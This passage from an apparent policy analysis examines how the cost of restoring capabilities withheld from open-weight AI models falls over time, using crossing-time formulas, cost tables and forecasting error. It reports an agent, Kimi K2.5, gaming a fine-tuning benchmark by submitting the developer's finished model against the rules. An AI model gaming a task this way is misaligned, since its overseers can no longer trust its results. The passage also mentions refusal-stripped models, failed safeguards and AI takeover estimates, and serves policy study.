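Fine-tuning can transfer these agents' expertise to an open-weight model. Gao and colleagues built 281 practice tasks, mostly from published papers, and recorded stronger models working on them. They kept 324 good sessions and fine-tuned a Qwen model with 35 billion weights on them. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model completed at least one training run in only 15 of the benchmark's 28 settings. In the others, its scripts often did not work. After fine-tuning, it completed at least one run in all 28, and its score rose from 13.1 to 29.95. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 27.8 under the same conditions. The team published its code and data.

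Someone using a closed model as a fine-tuning agent depends on a company that can refuse the request or close the account. An agent built from open weights removes that dependence. So far the results cover only target models of up to 4 billion weights, and the team had downloaded suitable datasets in advance, so the agent had less searching to do. The trained agent was weak on competition mathematics because its teachers had rarely succeeded at it, which left few good examples to learn from.

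### The first restorer and everyone after

In the *PostTrainBench* experiments, one agent, Kimi K2.5, repeatedly failed to train its base model and then submitted the developer's own fine-tuned version instead. The benchmark's rules forbade this, but people outside a benchmark aren't bound by them, so it makes sense for them to download a finished model when one is available.

In the earlier example of a speech model released without its encoder, the first team to rebuild the encoder pays the full $1 million. How much the next team pays depends on what the first one publishes.

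| What the first team publishes | What the next team still pays for | Cost to the next team |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | $1,000,000 |
| Code and settings | Compute and recordings | About $850,000 |
| Code, settings and recordings | Compute | About $600,000 |
| The finished encoder | A download | Almost nothing |

The costs in the middle rows are probably too high, since a team with working settings also avoids the compute that the first team spent on failed runs. The last row has no cost floor either, because nobody has to collect the recordings again.

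The first restorer and later users face different costs, so anyone setting a restoration-cost criterion has to specify which cost it uses. The release-time estimate is normally the first restorer's cost. Comparing that figure with the budget of a typical misuser is a mistake if somebody with a larger budget might restore the capability and publish it. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI, for example, sorts actors into four tiers, but once a restoration is published, actors in the lowest tier can use a capability that only those in the highest tier could have restored themselves.

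The capability then becomes widely available if anyone pays to restore it and publishes the result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 groups in the world could afford the $1 million, and that each independently has a 2 per cent chance per year of rebuilding the encoder and releasing it. The chance that at least one does so is 64 per cent within a year and 95 per cent within three. Criminals could therefore get the capability even if none of them would spend $1 million to rebuild it.

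The chance that someone will publish a restored model depends on the capability. Many people have good reasons to want image generation or a voice that sounds like their own, and a university group or a company might restore either and publish it openly, as Anole's makers did with their code. Few people with legitimate aims would publish a model restored to give dangerous biological advice, and an attacker who restored one would have reason to keep it secret. For such a capability, the first restorer's cost may stay the relevant figure for years. This reluctance to publish gives weaker protection where the withheld behaviour is merely embarrassing to the developer. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), models with their refusals removed already circulate in underground communities.

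### How soon derivatives appear

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) defines a *derived model* as one that starts from another model's weights and is then changed by further training, quantisation or other means. *Is Open Source the Future of AI?* (2025) tracked derived versions of models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI that improved on the originals' average benchmark scores. After adjusting for the number of derivatives each model had, it found that the community seems to use up most of the helpful approaches in about a month. Improvements continue after that, but more slowly. Anole similarly appeared within weeks of Chameleon.

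People also build new derivatives from existing ones. Laufer and colleagues traced 146 derivatives back to one IBM language model, over five generations. Of its 18 direct descendants, 13 were quantised copies and 5 were fine-tuned versions. All the later generations came from two of the fine-tuned versions. In the ten largest model families, growth was slow at first, then fast, then slow again. The researchers also found that licences tend to become more permissive from one generation to the next, sometimes in breach of the original terms, so a research-only licence like Chameleon's may not limit what people do with a restored version.

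Most of these derivatives restore no withheld capability, and a higher benchmark score does not by itself mean that one has been restored. The one-month figure is still a useful warning about popular models. If a cheap restoration exists and enough people want it, they will probably find it before the developer has time to reconsider the release. A model that gets through the first month intact has withstood only the methods known at the time and the effort people chose to make. New methods can appear later, as QLoRA did two years after LoRA.

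### What does not spread with the code

Downloading a model is cheap, but running it may be expensive. At four bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 500 GB, so holding it in memory requires 21 consumer graphics cards. A later user can instead rent hardware or find a company that offers the restored model as a service, but both leave records. The experiments with AI agents provide little evidence about models of this size. The agents also did not match the developers' own fine-tuning overall, and that fine-tuning takes thousands of GPU-hours.

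Published code also contains little *tacit knowledge*, which people acquire by doing the work and rarely write down. Chan and colleagues thought this might limit how useful a fine-tuned model could be to someone attempting a physical attack. Even a model trained on every published document about a laboratory technique would lack what the documents leave out. They also named the availability of data as a significant uncertainty in their argument. Three years of better tools have not removed that uncertainty, because an agent can find published datasets faster than a person can but cannot download unpublished ones.

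The same tools also have many good uses. For example, Chan and colleagues note that researchers had to fine-tune models themselves to establish the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". They also hoped that volunteers would adapt open models to languages that large companies neglect, but Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives on Hugging Face drift from supporting many languages towards supporting only English. Of the models that state a language, over three-quarters list English.

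Cheaper fine-tuning could also help defenders, for example to find software flaws before attackers do. But Chan and colleagues judged that it would probably help attackers more with chemical and biological attacks. States struggle to deter these attacks mainly because they lack sensors in the right places to identify the attackers, and a better model does not supply the missing measurements. Chan and colleagues did not extend this judgement to every field, and they left open whether attackers or defenders would benefit more in computer security.

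## Projecting a restoration cost over the years after release

The *crossing time* is how long after release the restoration cost drops below the amount set in the developer's criterion. A developer can estimate it on release day from a starting cost and a yearly rate of decline. The calculation is simple, but the rate is hard to choose because the components of a restoration cost fall at very different speeds, and some may hardly fall at all.

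### The crossing-time formula

If a cost C falls by a factor g each year, it stands at C/gᵗ after t years. Setting this equal to the amount B and solving for t gives the crossing time T:

T = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If a restoration costs $1 million and that cost falls fivefold a year, it reaches a set amount of $100,000 after T = ln(10)/ln(5) = 2.30/1.61, or about 1.4 years. Researchers often give a halving time instead of a yearly factor. A cost that halves every n months has g = 2^(12/n), so one that halves every nine months falls about 2.5-fold each year.

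Because of the logarithm, a higher starting cost delays the crossing by less than one might expect. If the cost falls fivefold a year, a restoration that starts at $10 million falls below a given threshold only 1.4 years later than one that starts at $1 million. If the cost falls only as fast as chips improve, by a factor of 1.49 a year, the delay is 5.8 years.

Errors in the starting cost also move the crossing time. The two H100 rental prices that EconoTimes reported for mid-October 2026 were 29 per cent apart. If compute is the entire cost of a restoration, that gap moves the crossing time by about two months at the fivefold rate and by nearly eight months at the hardware rate.

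### Multiplying hardware and algorithmic gains

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions. Hardware converts dollars into arithmetic operations, and algorithms convert operations into performance. Gains in the two multiply, so if chips deliver 1.5 times as many operations per dollar as a year ago and a new method needs a third as many operations, the cost of the same result falls by a factor of 4.5.

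Their figures allow a rough check. The price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, a factor of 1.41 a year. The computation needed to train a model to classify images from ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93 per cent accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a factor of 2.52 a year. Together, these trends would cut the cost by a factor of 3.56 a year, or about 160 in four years, taking a $1,000 training run in 2017 down to about $6 in 2021. The reported cost fell from over $1,000 to $5.

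Multiplying the two rates counts a gain twice if both include it. This mistake is easiest to make with a rate measured in dollars. The cost of matching GPT-2 fell about 2.5-fold a year, and that figure already includes the gain from better chips. Multiplying it by a further 1.49 a year for hardware would overstate the fall by a factor of 16 over seven years.

Gains from smaller number formats are harder to classify as hardware or software progress. Pilz and colleagues cite work that found that moving from 32-bit to 16-bit and 8-bit numbers was one of the main drivers of AI hardware improvement. Chips do more operations per second in the smaller formats, but training benefits only if the method tolerates the rounding. One researcher may count the gain as faster hardware, while another who times training runs may count it as better software. A projection that takes its hardware rate from the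 first and its software rate from the second counts the gain twice.

Epoch AI says that better data accounts for much of the measured software gain. If so, a forecaster who estimates data costs separately may count the same improvement twice by applying the full software rate to the compute cost and also letting the data cost fall.

The two rates are also not independent. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the largest past algorithmic advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. If chips stop getting cheaper, new methods may arrive more slowly too. A forecaster who overestimates one rate is then likely to overestimate the other, and the errors compound.

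### The twelve-year calculation

In 2023, Chan and colleagues used the crossing-time formula to answer the objection that cheaper fine-tuning of published models would make little difference, because algorithmic progress would soon let anyone train a dangerous model from scratch. They took the reported $100 million cost of training GPT-4, assumed that it halved every nine months, and calculated that it would take about 12 years to fall 100,000-fold, to $1,000. They thought this would be valuable time for building defences such as broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, or for strengthening liability law.

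The nine-month halving time comes from image recognition. Estimates for language models range from a factor of 3 per year to the factor of 60 per year that MIRI published for developers who are catching up, so the projected cost depends heavily on which estimate is used.

| Yearly fall in cost | Years from $100 million to $1,000 |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (halving every nine months) | 12.5 |
| 3-fold | 10.5 |
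| 6-fold | 6.4 |
| 16-fold | 4.2 |
| 60-fold | 2.8 |

Even the image-recognition rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* gives it as 0.4 powers of ten a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 0.244 to 0.775. At the ends of that interval, five powers of ten would take 20.5 years or 6.5 years. The calculation also leaves out cheaper hardware. If chips improve at the rate Pilz and colleagues report, the estimate falls from 12 years to about 9.

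All these figures describe training a new model from scratch, which starts at a different cost than restoring a capability and gets cheaper at a different rate. The twelve-year figure is therefore a poor guide to how long a partial release stays hard to restore. It does give an upper limit, since nobody would pay more to restore a capability than to train a new model that has it.

### Adding a cost floor

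A single rate of decline suits a cost with a single component. Suppose instead that a $1 million restoration needs $800,000 of compute, whose cost falls fivefold a year, and $200,000 of data and labour, whose cost falls 20 per cent a year. The 20 per cent is an assumption, because nobody has measured how fast data and labour costs fall for restorations. But some decline is reasonable to expect, since tools save labour and, as Pilz and colleagues note, better algorithms reduce the data a model needs as well as the computation.

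The table compares this compute-heavy release with a data-heavy one that has the same total cost, but with $200,000 for compute and $800,000 for data and labour. The last column shows the result of applying the fivefold rate to the whole million.

| Years after release | Compute-heavy | Data-heavy | Everything falls fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | $320,000 | $680,000 | $200,000 |
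| 2 | $160,000 | $520,000 | $40,000 |
| 3 | $109,000 | $411,000 | $8,000 |
| 4 | $83,000 | $328,000 | $1,600 |
| Crossing time for $100,000 | 3.3 years | 9.3 years | 1.4 years |

The two releases have the same estimated restoration cost on release day, so a criterion based only on that estimate gives them the same result, even though one stays above the set amount nearly three times as long as the other.

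After three years, compute makes up $6,400 of the compute-heavy release's remaining $109,000 restoration cost. If compute had been free from the first day, the cost would have fallen below $100,000 after 3.1 years instead of 3.3. The date depends mainly on how fast data and labour get cheaper. If they never did, the cost would level off at $200,000.

The total also falls more slowly each year, by a factor of 3.1 in the first year, 2 in the second, and about 1.5 in the third. Projecting the first year's rate forward would put the crossing after two years, more than a year too early.

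Electricity from coal shows the same pattern over a much longer period. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, point out that the inflation-adjusted price of coal has no long-term trend over 150 years, and that fuel makes up about 40 per cent of the cost of coal-fired electricity. Cheaper power stations cannot bring the cost of electricity below the cost of the fuel.

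### What a smooth curve leaves out

The cost of restoring a capability can fall suddenly. If Meta had estimated that restoring Chameleon's image generation would cost $100,000 and projected a fivefold fall each year, the projected cost would have taken nearly six years to reach $8. Chern and colleagues restored it within weeks of the release, spending $8 on compute.

A forecaster can assign a probability to such a discovery without knowing when it will happen. Suppose that each year there is a 10 per cent chance that someone finds a method that cuts the data-heavy release's restoration cost below $100,000 in one step. The chance that this happens within five years is 41 per cent, and it reaches 50 per cent after 6.6 years. Allowing for such a discovery therefore brings the even-odds date forward from 9.3 years to 6.6.

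Publishing a restored model has the same effect. If there is also a 5 per cent yearly chance that some group pays the full price and publishes the result, the chance that the barrier is gone within five years rises to 54 per cent. In reality that yearly chance would grow over time, because more groups can afford a restoration at $400,000 than at $1 million. The smooth curve is therefore still useful for estimating how many groups could be the first to pay.

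GPU rents can rise, which raises the cost of restoration. According to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian news report that cites the price tracker Ornn, H100 rents fell to about 23 per cent below their January 2026 level during the first quarter, but by late October were 54 per cent above it. Rents can also change a lot within a month. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, a Korean report, reports that Ornn's price rose from $2.69 an hour in early August to $3.28 a month later.

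How much such a rise delays the crossing depends on the cost floor. Suppose the fivefold yearly fall consists of a 1.49-fold gain from chips and a 3.36-fold gain from methods, and that rents rise 54 per cent in the first year instead of falling. The compute-heavy release then needs $367,000 of compute after one year instead of $160,000. If the fivefold fall resumes after that, the cost crosses $100,000 less than two months later than it would have without the rise. If compute were the only cost, the delay would be about six months. Some people could avoid most of the increase by using older chips, since the A100's rent rose only 9 per cent in Ornn's figures.

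The cheapest way to obtain a capability can also change from restoring it to training a new model. If the compute cost of restoring the compute-heavy release falls only 1.49-fold a year, a slower rate than assumed earlier, because the model's design is fixed and nobody finds a better fine-tuning method, the total restoration cost takes 6.7 years to fall below $100,000. Training a new model with the capability might need $20 million of compute at release, but that cost can fall 6-fold a year because a new model can use every improvement in design. Even if the new model needs the same $200,000 of data and labour, training it becomes cheaper than restoration after 2.3 years and costs less than $100,000 after 3.9 years.

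The restoration cost as defined here covers only work on the published parts, so it would still be well above the set amount on that date. But by then the capability would be affordable without the release. A projection meant to inform a decision therefore has to follow every serious route, including those that look far too expensive on release day, and take the lowest cost in each year.

### How past forecasts of these rates fared

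Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* forecast when AI would match human abilities. The forecast depended on how fast computing would get cheaper and algorithms more efficient. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares the report's rates with later measurements by Epoch AI. Cotra's forecast for the price of computation was close. She forecast that algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year, but the measured rate was about 200 per cent, a threefold gain each year.

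This error makes a very large difference to crossing times. A cost that falls 1.3-fold a year takes 8.8 years to fall tenfold, while one that falls threefold a year takes 2.1 years. A developer who released a model in 2020 relying on the slower rate would have expected a barrier to last four times as long as it did, at least where the cost was pretraining compute.

Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study and assumed slower progress than it had found, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for human-level ability in general. The retrospective attributes much of the error to the choice of AlexNet, an easy target on which most of the gains had already been made. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

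The choice of target could skew a restoration forecast in the other direction, because the fast rates measured since then come from large pretraining runs.

Farmer and Lafond tested a simpler kind of forecast on a larger scale. They collected cost histories for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. From many past dates, they then projected later costs using only the few years of data before each date. Up to 11 years ahead, the projections showed no significant bias. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than projected. These results are encouraging for trend lines, but only for technologies already known to be improving. The 13 technologies they set aside included nuclear electricity, whose cost had tended to rise and which experts had for decades forecast at about a third of its eventual cost.

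### From a single date to a range

Farmer and Lafond also worked out how wrong a trend line is likely to be. In their model, the logarithm of a cost changes each year by a fixed trend plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock and the forecaster estimates the trend from m past yearly changes, the expected squared error after τ years is approximately

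K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term of the squared error comes from future shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the trend exactly. The second comes from error in estimating the trend, and it becomes the larger of the two as the forecast reaches further ahead. When the trend is estimated from five past changes, the second term accounts for half the squared error five years out and two-thirds ten years out.

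From this follows the chance that a cost has fallen below the set amount B by year τ:

P(τ) = Φ( (τ ln g − ln(C/B)) / (K √(τ + τ²/m)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. At the crossing time from the simple formula, the numerator is zero and P is one half. Farmer and Lafond illustrate this with solar panels, whose cost was falling about 10 per cent a year. The panels had an even chance of being cheaper after 11 years than an imagined rival that initially cost a third as much and didn't improve, however variable the rival's cost was. A developer who needs a barrier to last three years and calculates a crossing time of three years therefore accepts about a 50 per cent chance of failure.

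The range around that date can be very wide, because technologies that improve faster also tend to improve less steadily. The fastest in Farmer and Lafond's collection was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell about 2.3-fold a year on average. The rate varied so much that anything from no fall to a fivefold fall in a single year would have been normal. If a $1 million restoration cost behaved the same way, and the forecast were based on 12 past changes, the cost would have a 10 per cent chance of being below $100,000 after 15 months, a 50 per cent chance after 2.7 years, and a 90 per cent chance only after about 7 years.

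This range is probably too narrow. Farmer and Lafond found that a good or bad year tends to be followed by another of the same kind, which roughly doubles the squared error. Also, no 12-year record exists for any restoration cost. Finally, P(τ) is the chance that the cost is below the set amount on a given date. A developer who can't withdraw the weights should care about the chance that the cost has been below that amount at any time up to that date, which is at least as high.

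Without a record from which to estimate K, a developer can still vary the assumptions and report the whole set of results. For the compute-heavy release above, the crossing times in years are:

| Compute falls each year | Data and labour fall 10% a year | 20% a year | 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49-fold | 9.0 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| 5-fold | 6.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 60-fold | 6.6 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

The release meets the criterion in all nine cases over a one-year horizon and in five of them over a five-year horizon. Researchers disagree most about whether the cost of compute falls 5-fold or 60-fold a year, but the difference matters little unless data and labour are also getting cheaper quickly. The rate at which data and labour get cheaper matters in every row, and it is the only rate nobody has measured.

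## Should a cost judged at release be discounted for later years?

*Discounting for later costs* means judging a partial release by the lowest restoration cost the developer expects within a stated number of years, instead of the cost estimated at release. Over a three-year horizon, the compute-heavy release in the last section would count as a barrier of $109,000, even though restoring the capability costs $1 million on release day. In economics, discounting usually means giving less weight to harms further in the future. Here, it lowers the estimated barrier, which makes the criterion harder to pass.

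The case for discounting has five premises:

1. Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication.
2. The harm depends on what restoration costs when someone attempts it.
3. That cost falls after release, at a rate that forecasters can bound.
4. The cost drops below the set amount while the capability is still dangerous.
5. Nothing else offsets the fall.

If all five are true, a developer who relies on the release-time estimate will approve some releases that the criterion should have stopped. Most of the disagreement is about how well anyone can forecast the cost, how long the danger lasts and what else changes in the meantime.

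### Control after publication

Nobody can delete every copy of published weights, so any later control has to act on something else, such as the chips. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, proposes that AI chips should log training runs and limit the computing power of jobs whose activity can't be verified. This would leave a record of a large restoration. Gomes acknowledges that older chips make the transition difficult, and small restorations run well on older chips. For example, Chern and colleagues needed eight A100s for half an hour. Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, considers export controls on chips useless against someone with eight GPUs in a basement, though more realistic for limiting who can build the largest computing clusters. The first premise is therefore safe for cheap restorations and slightly less safe for one that needs $600,000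 of compute.

A developer who wrongly withholds a model loses a year of its benefits but can publish it next year, whereas a developer can't undo publishing it. This is a reason to wait whenever better evidence is close, for example when a team hired to attack the model will finish in two months.

### The cost on the day someone acts

Chan and colleagues place potential attackers on a scale by how much each would gain from an attack after costs. Cheaper fine-tuning raises everyone's net gain, so more of them would profit from attacking. An attacker in 2029 weighs what restoration costs in 2029, so the 2026 cost doesn't affect his decision.

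This holds only if restoration is what stops him. Chan and colleagues cite an argument that the main obstacle to a biological attack is laboratory testing. If so, a fall in the restoration cost from $1 million to $100,000 would produce fewer extra attacks than it would if restoration were the main obstacle. For a capability that does harm through a computer alone, such as voice cloning for fraud, fewer obstacles remain once the model works.

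The lowest cost within the horizon also doesn't distinguish a barrier that fails in the first month of a five-year horizon from one that fails in the last. A developer can correct for this by also reporting the *exposure*, the length of time within the horizon that the cost is below the threshold. With a $100,000 threshold, the compute-heavy release has an exposure of 1.7 years out of five. Chameleon's image generation, which outsiders restored within weeks, was exposed for almost the whole period.

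### An uncertain forecast against the benefits of openness

Discounting can block a useful release today because the cost of restoring the withheld capability might fall later. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (Brooks, 2025) makes a more general version of this objection. Brooks, a former head of public policy at Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only when it poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. He also argues that the evidence for a restriction should meet a minimum level of confidence, and he thinks arguments for restricting advanced models often rest on speculative projections.

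The benefits Gomes has in mind are that people can inspect an open model for hidden faults, adapt it to their own work and run it without sending private data to its developer. He reports that by August 2025 developers had shared over 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. He adds that many countries have no other route to advanced AI, citing a 2024 count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions (clusters of data centres that rent out computing power) and only 30 of those had regions with GPUs.

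The objection isn't decisive, because a developer can't avoid forecasting. Using the release-time estimate for a three-year horizon means forecasting that the cost won't fall at all. That can happen over one year, as the GPU rents of 2026 showed, but over several years some fall is much more plausible, because methods and tools improve even when rents don't fall.

The bounds on how fast the cost falls are wide, however. Under the nine sets of assumptions in the last section, the compute-heavy release's crossing time ranges from 1.4 to 9 years. Over a three-year horizon, the release passes in seven cases and fails in two. The bounds settle the decision if a release passes or fails in every case, and otherwise show which assumption the decision depends on. Here, data and labour get 40 per cent cheaper each year in both of the cases that fail.

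Brooks's confidence test also gives different answers at different times. He wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the model helped with developing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) and with offensive cyber operations, and its safeguards blocked neither. This evaluation doesn't measure how much a real attacker would gain, but the case for restriction no longer rests only on projection, at least for computer security.

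How much openness a developer gives up depends on what it does after a release fails the test. The developer can publish later, or make the capability harder to restore, for instance by filtering the training data instead of damaging one layer of the finished model. In both cases, users get most of the benefits that Brooks lists, and they lose them all only if the developer never publishes.

Greenblatt (2025) tries to quantify both sides in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*. He estimates that open-weight models able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. That is a loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and he doubts that the ordinary benefits of openness are worth as much. He calls the estimate quite uncertain, and its figures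 are not quite consistent. He puts the added chance of such a pandemic at somewhat more than 0.1 per cent a year and COVID-19's deaths at 30 million, which gives a little over 30,000 expected deaths a year. An estimate of 100,000 would require a chance of about 0.3 per cent or deadlier pandemics.

With a partial release, this harm begins only once the cost of restoring the withheld capabilities falls below the set amount. If there is a 10 per cent chance that this has happened by a given year, Greenblatt's figures imply an expected loss of $10 billion to $100 billion for that year. But his estimate compares a world with such open models to a world with none, so any one release could account for far less of the loss.

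Even so, Greenblatt thinks releases at this level of ability probably do more good than harm, because researchers outside the large companies need open weights to study how to control much more powerful systems, which he thinks have a roughly 30 per cent chance of taking over. He wouldn't campaign for the releases, given the deaths he expects, and he thinks open weights will become harmful once models can substantially speed up AI research. Someone who accepts his figures for pandemics but expects later AI to be safe would conclude that the releases do more harm than good. A better forecast of restoration costs wouldn't settle this disagreement, which is about the value of openness.

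### A horizon that ends

A developer who must keep a barrier up forever can publish almost nothing. If the cost of restoration falls fivefold a year, it must start at $500,000 to still be $100,000 after one year, at $12.5 million after three years, and at nearly $1 trillion after ten. Scarce data can slow the fall, but one discovery can still end the barrier. If the chance of such a discovery is 10 per cent a year, as assumed earlier, the chance that someone has made one is 65 per cent after ten years and 88 per cent after twenty.

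Toner explains why by distinguishing two kinds of policy target. A *frontier target* covers the most advanced systems at the time, which keep getting more expensive to train. A *fixed-capability target* covers one level of ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, and the cost of reaching that level falls quickly once someone has reached it. A restoration-cost criterion has a fixed-capability target. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could watch enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. An article from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, notes that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

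Later costs still matter for as long as the barrier is useful. Two events can end its usefulness. Defences may become good enough that the capability no longer does serious harm, or people may be able to get it elsewhere for less than the set amount. A developer should set the horizon at the earlier of the two, plus a margin for delay, rather than pick five years because it is a round number.

If a developer estimates the crossing time first, it can choose a horizon just short of it, so that every release passes. Fixing the horizon beforehand, based on evidence about defences and rival models, prevents this.

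For some capabilities, it is hard to say when the risk will end. Greenblatt expects the biological risk to disappear only with much better defences, which far more capable AI might have to invent. But he also thinks strict screening of synthetic DNA orders could remove most of the risk from models that merely help amateurs. A developer could therefore set its horizon at the date when strict screening takes effect in the countries that make most synthetic DNA. The date might slip, but the horizon is still finite, and anyone can check whether screening has taken effect. This horizon holds only for the level of quality the developer specified, because Greenblatt doesn't expect screening to be enough once models help substantially with advanced weapons research.

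### The time defences take

Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors the *critical period*. Toner calls the gap between the most advanced models and the widely available ones an *adaptation buffer*, because people can use it to see what attackers will soon be able to do and prepare. Her examples include training the companies that run critical infrastructure and building the newest models into defensive software for computer security, and screening, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring for biology. She offers these as a sketch, since she is an expert in neither field. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also urges more work on adaptation, calling it a crucial complement to restricting what models can do.

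This work suggests an objection to discounting. A barrier that fails after three years still delays access to the capability by three years, but the developer gets no credit for that delay under a criterion with a five-year horizon. Toner sees value in short delays. She supports the current practice of releasing open models months or years after closed ones, and opposes only attempts to stop the spread indefinitely.

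How much the delay counts in favor of a partial release depends on what the developer would have done otherwise. If it would have published the complete model, the partial release delays attackers by the full time until the crossing. A developer that would have published nothing gains no delay from a partial release and may shorten the buffer, because the release gives attackers a starting point they didn't have.

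Defenders also have to use the time. Suppose a closed model first shows a dangerous ability in January 2027 and the defences take three years. If another developer publishes a partial release in July 2027, its barrier must last two and a half years, until January 2030. The compute-heavy release, with a crossing time of 3.3 years, holds until about October 2030. If the defences slip by a year, which is common in large public programmes, they arrive more than two months too late. If the whole cost fell fivefold a year, the barrier would fail in December 2028, and even defences that arrived on schedule would come 13 months after that.

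A developer who relies on adaptation should therefore show that the defences will arrive well before the crossing time, since the crossing is as likely to happen before that date as after it. A published plan is weak evidence of this, and a programme with a budget, a deadline and some equipment already in place is much better evidence.

Some capabilities may have no adequate defence. Pilz and colleagues expect the companies that spend most on computing to keep a lead, because the improvements that let small groups match last year's best model also improve the best model. Those companies could use their lead to protect others, for example by finding software flaws before attackers with weaker models do. But Pilz and colleagues warn that a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. The lead also shrinks when a capability reaches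 a ceiling. Once a cloned voice fools the speaker's family, a better cloning model adds little. Laws can also slow a defence, since protecting people from AI manipulation might require monitoring their private messages.

Toner doesn't claim that the buffer will be long enough. She says new techniques might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. A cheap restoration method would do this without a new model release to warn defenders. Still, even a rough crossing-time estimate can help them. Toner names better forecasts of dangerous capabilities as one of two ways to lengthen the buffer, so a developer who tells defenders when it expects its barrier to fail gives them a date to work towards.

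### Other models that supply the capability

Newer open models may provide a withheld capability before restoring it becomes cheap. In that case, the marginal risk of the partial release shrinks every month and may reach zero before then.

Open-weight models are a few months behind closed ones on general ability. Epoch AI compared them on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The average gap was four months, up from three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025. The gap grows to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one. Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released five months earlier.

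Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap between open and closed models may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more to public tests, and closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

The gap in computer security is similar. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that this leaves defenders less time to prepare. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in the joint test, but it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and failed the hardest levels of exploit development. The average lag can therefore be short even when the lag is longer on the hardest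 parts of a skill, which may be the parts a developer chose to withhold.

Models that fit on a home computer take longer to catch up. Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that a gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the 32-billion-weight EXAONE 4.0 scored 74 per cent in July 2025, against 75 per cent for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Epoch AI cautions that developers often optimise small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

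No 2026 measurement of this kind appears to exist, but in a talk covered by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a single 32 GB gaming card would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, about 18 months later. One speaker's prediction is weak evidence. Adding those 18 months to AISI's four to seven would put about two years between a closed model first showing a level of cyber ability and a gaming card running a model with that ability. Toner's rough figure for the same interval is also a couple of years.

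The table uses Commey's model of substitutes to show how much this matters for a partial release. It gives the chance that a would-be misuser still has no adequate substitute when the restoration cost reaches $100,000. The times at which the cost reaches that level are those of the three $1 million restorations in the last section. The rate of 0.95 a year is Commey's, and the two lower rates are invented to represent capabilities that few developers offer.

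| Release | Crossing time | Substitutes at 0.95 a year | 0.3 a year | 0.1 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cost falls fivefold a year | 1.4 years | 26% | 66% | 87% |
| Compute-heavy | 3.3 years | 4% | 37% | 72% |
| Data-heavy | 9.3 years | under 0.1% | 6% | 39% |

At the highest rate, discounting hardly matters for a barrier that lasts three years, because a substitute almost always arrives before the barrier fails. At the lowest rate, the compute-heavy release would probably still be the cheapest route to the capability when its barrier fails. The choice between these columns affects the decision more than most of the uncertainty about chips and algorithms does.

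### Developers who rely on each other's releases

The substitute rate depends on what other developers decide. Suppose five developers are each considering a release with an easily restored capability, and each would publish at an average rate of 0.2 releases a year. The first adds the other four developers' rates to get 0.8 a year, which gives only a 45 per cent chance that no substitute will appear within a year. It concludes that its own release adds little risk. If the other four reason the same way, all five publish only because each expected the others to provide substitutes.

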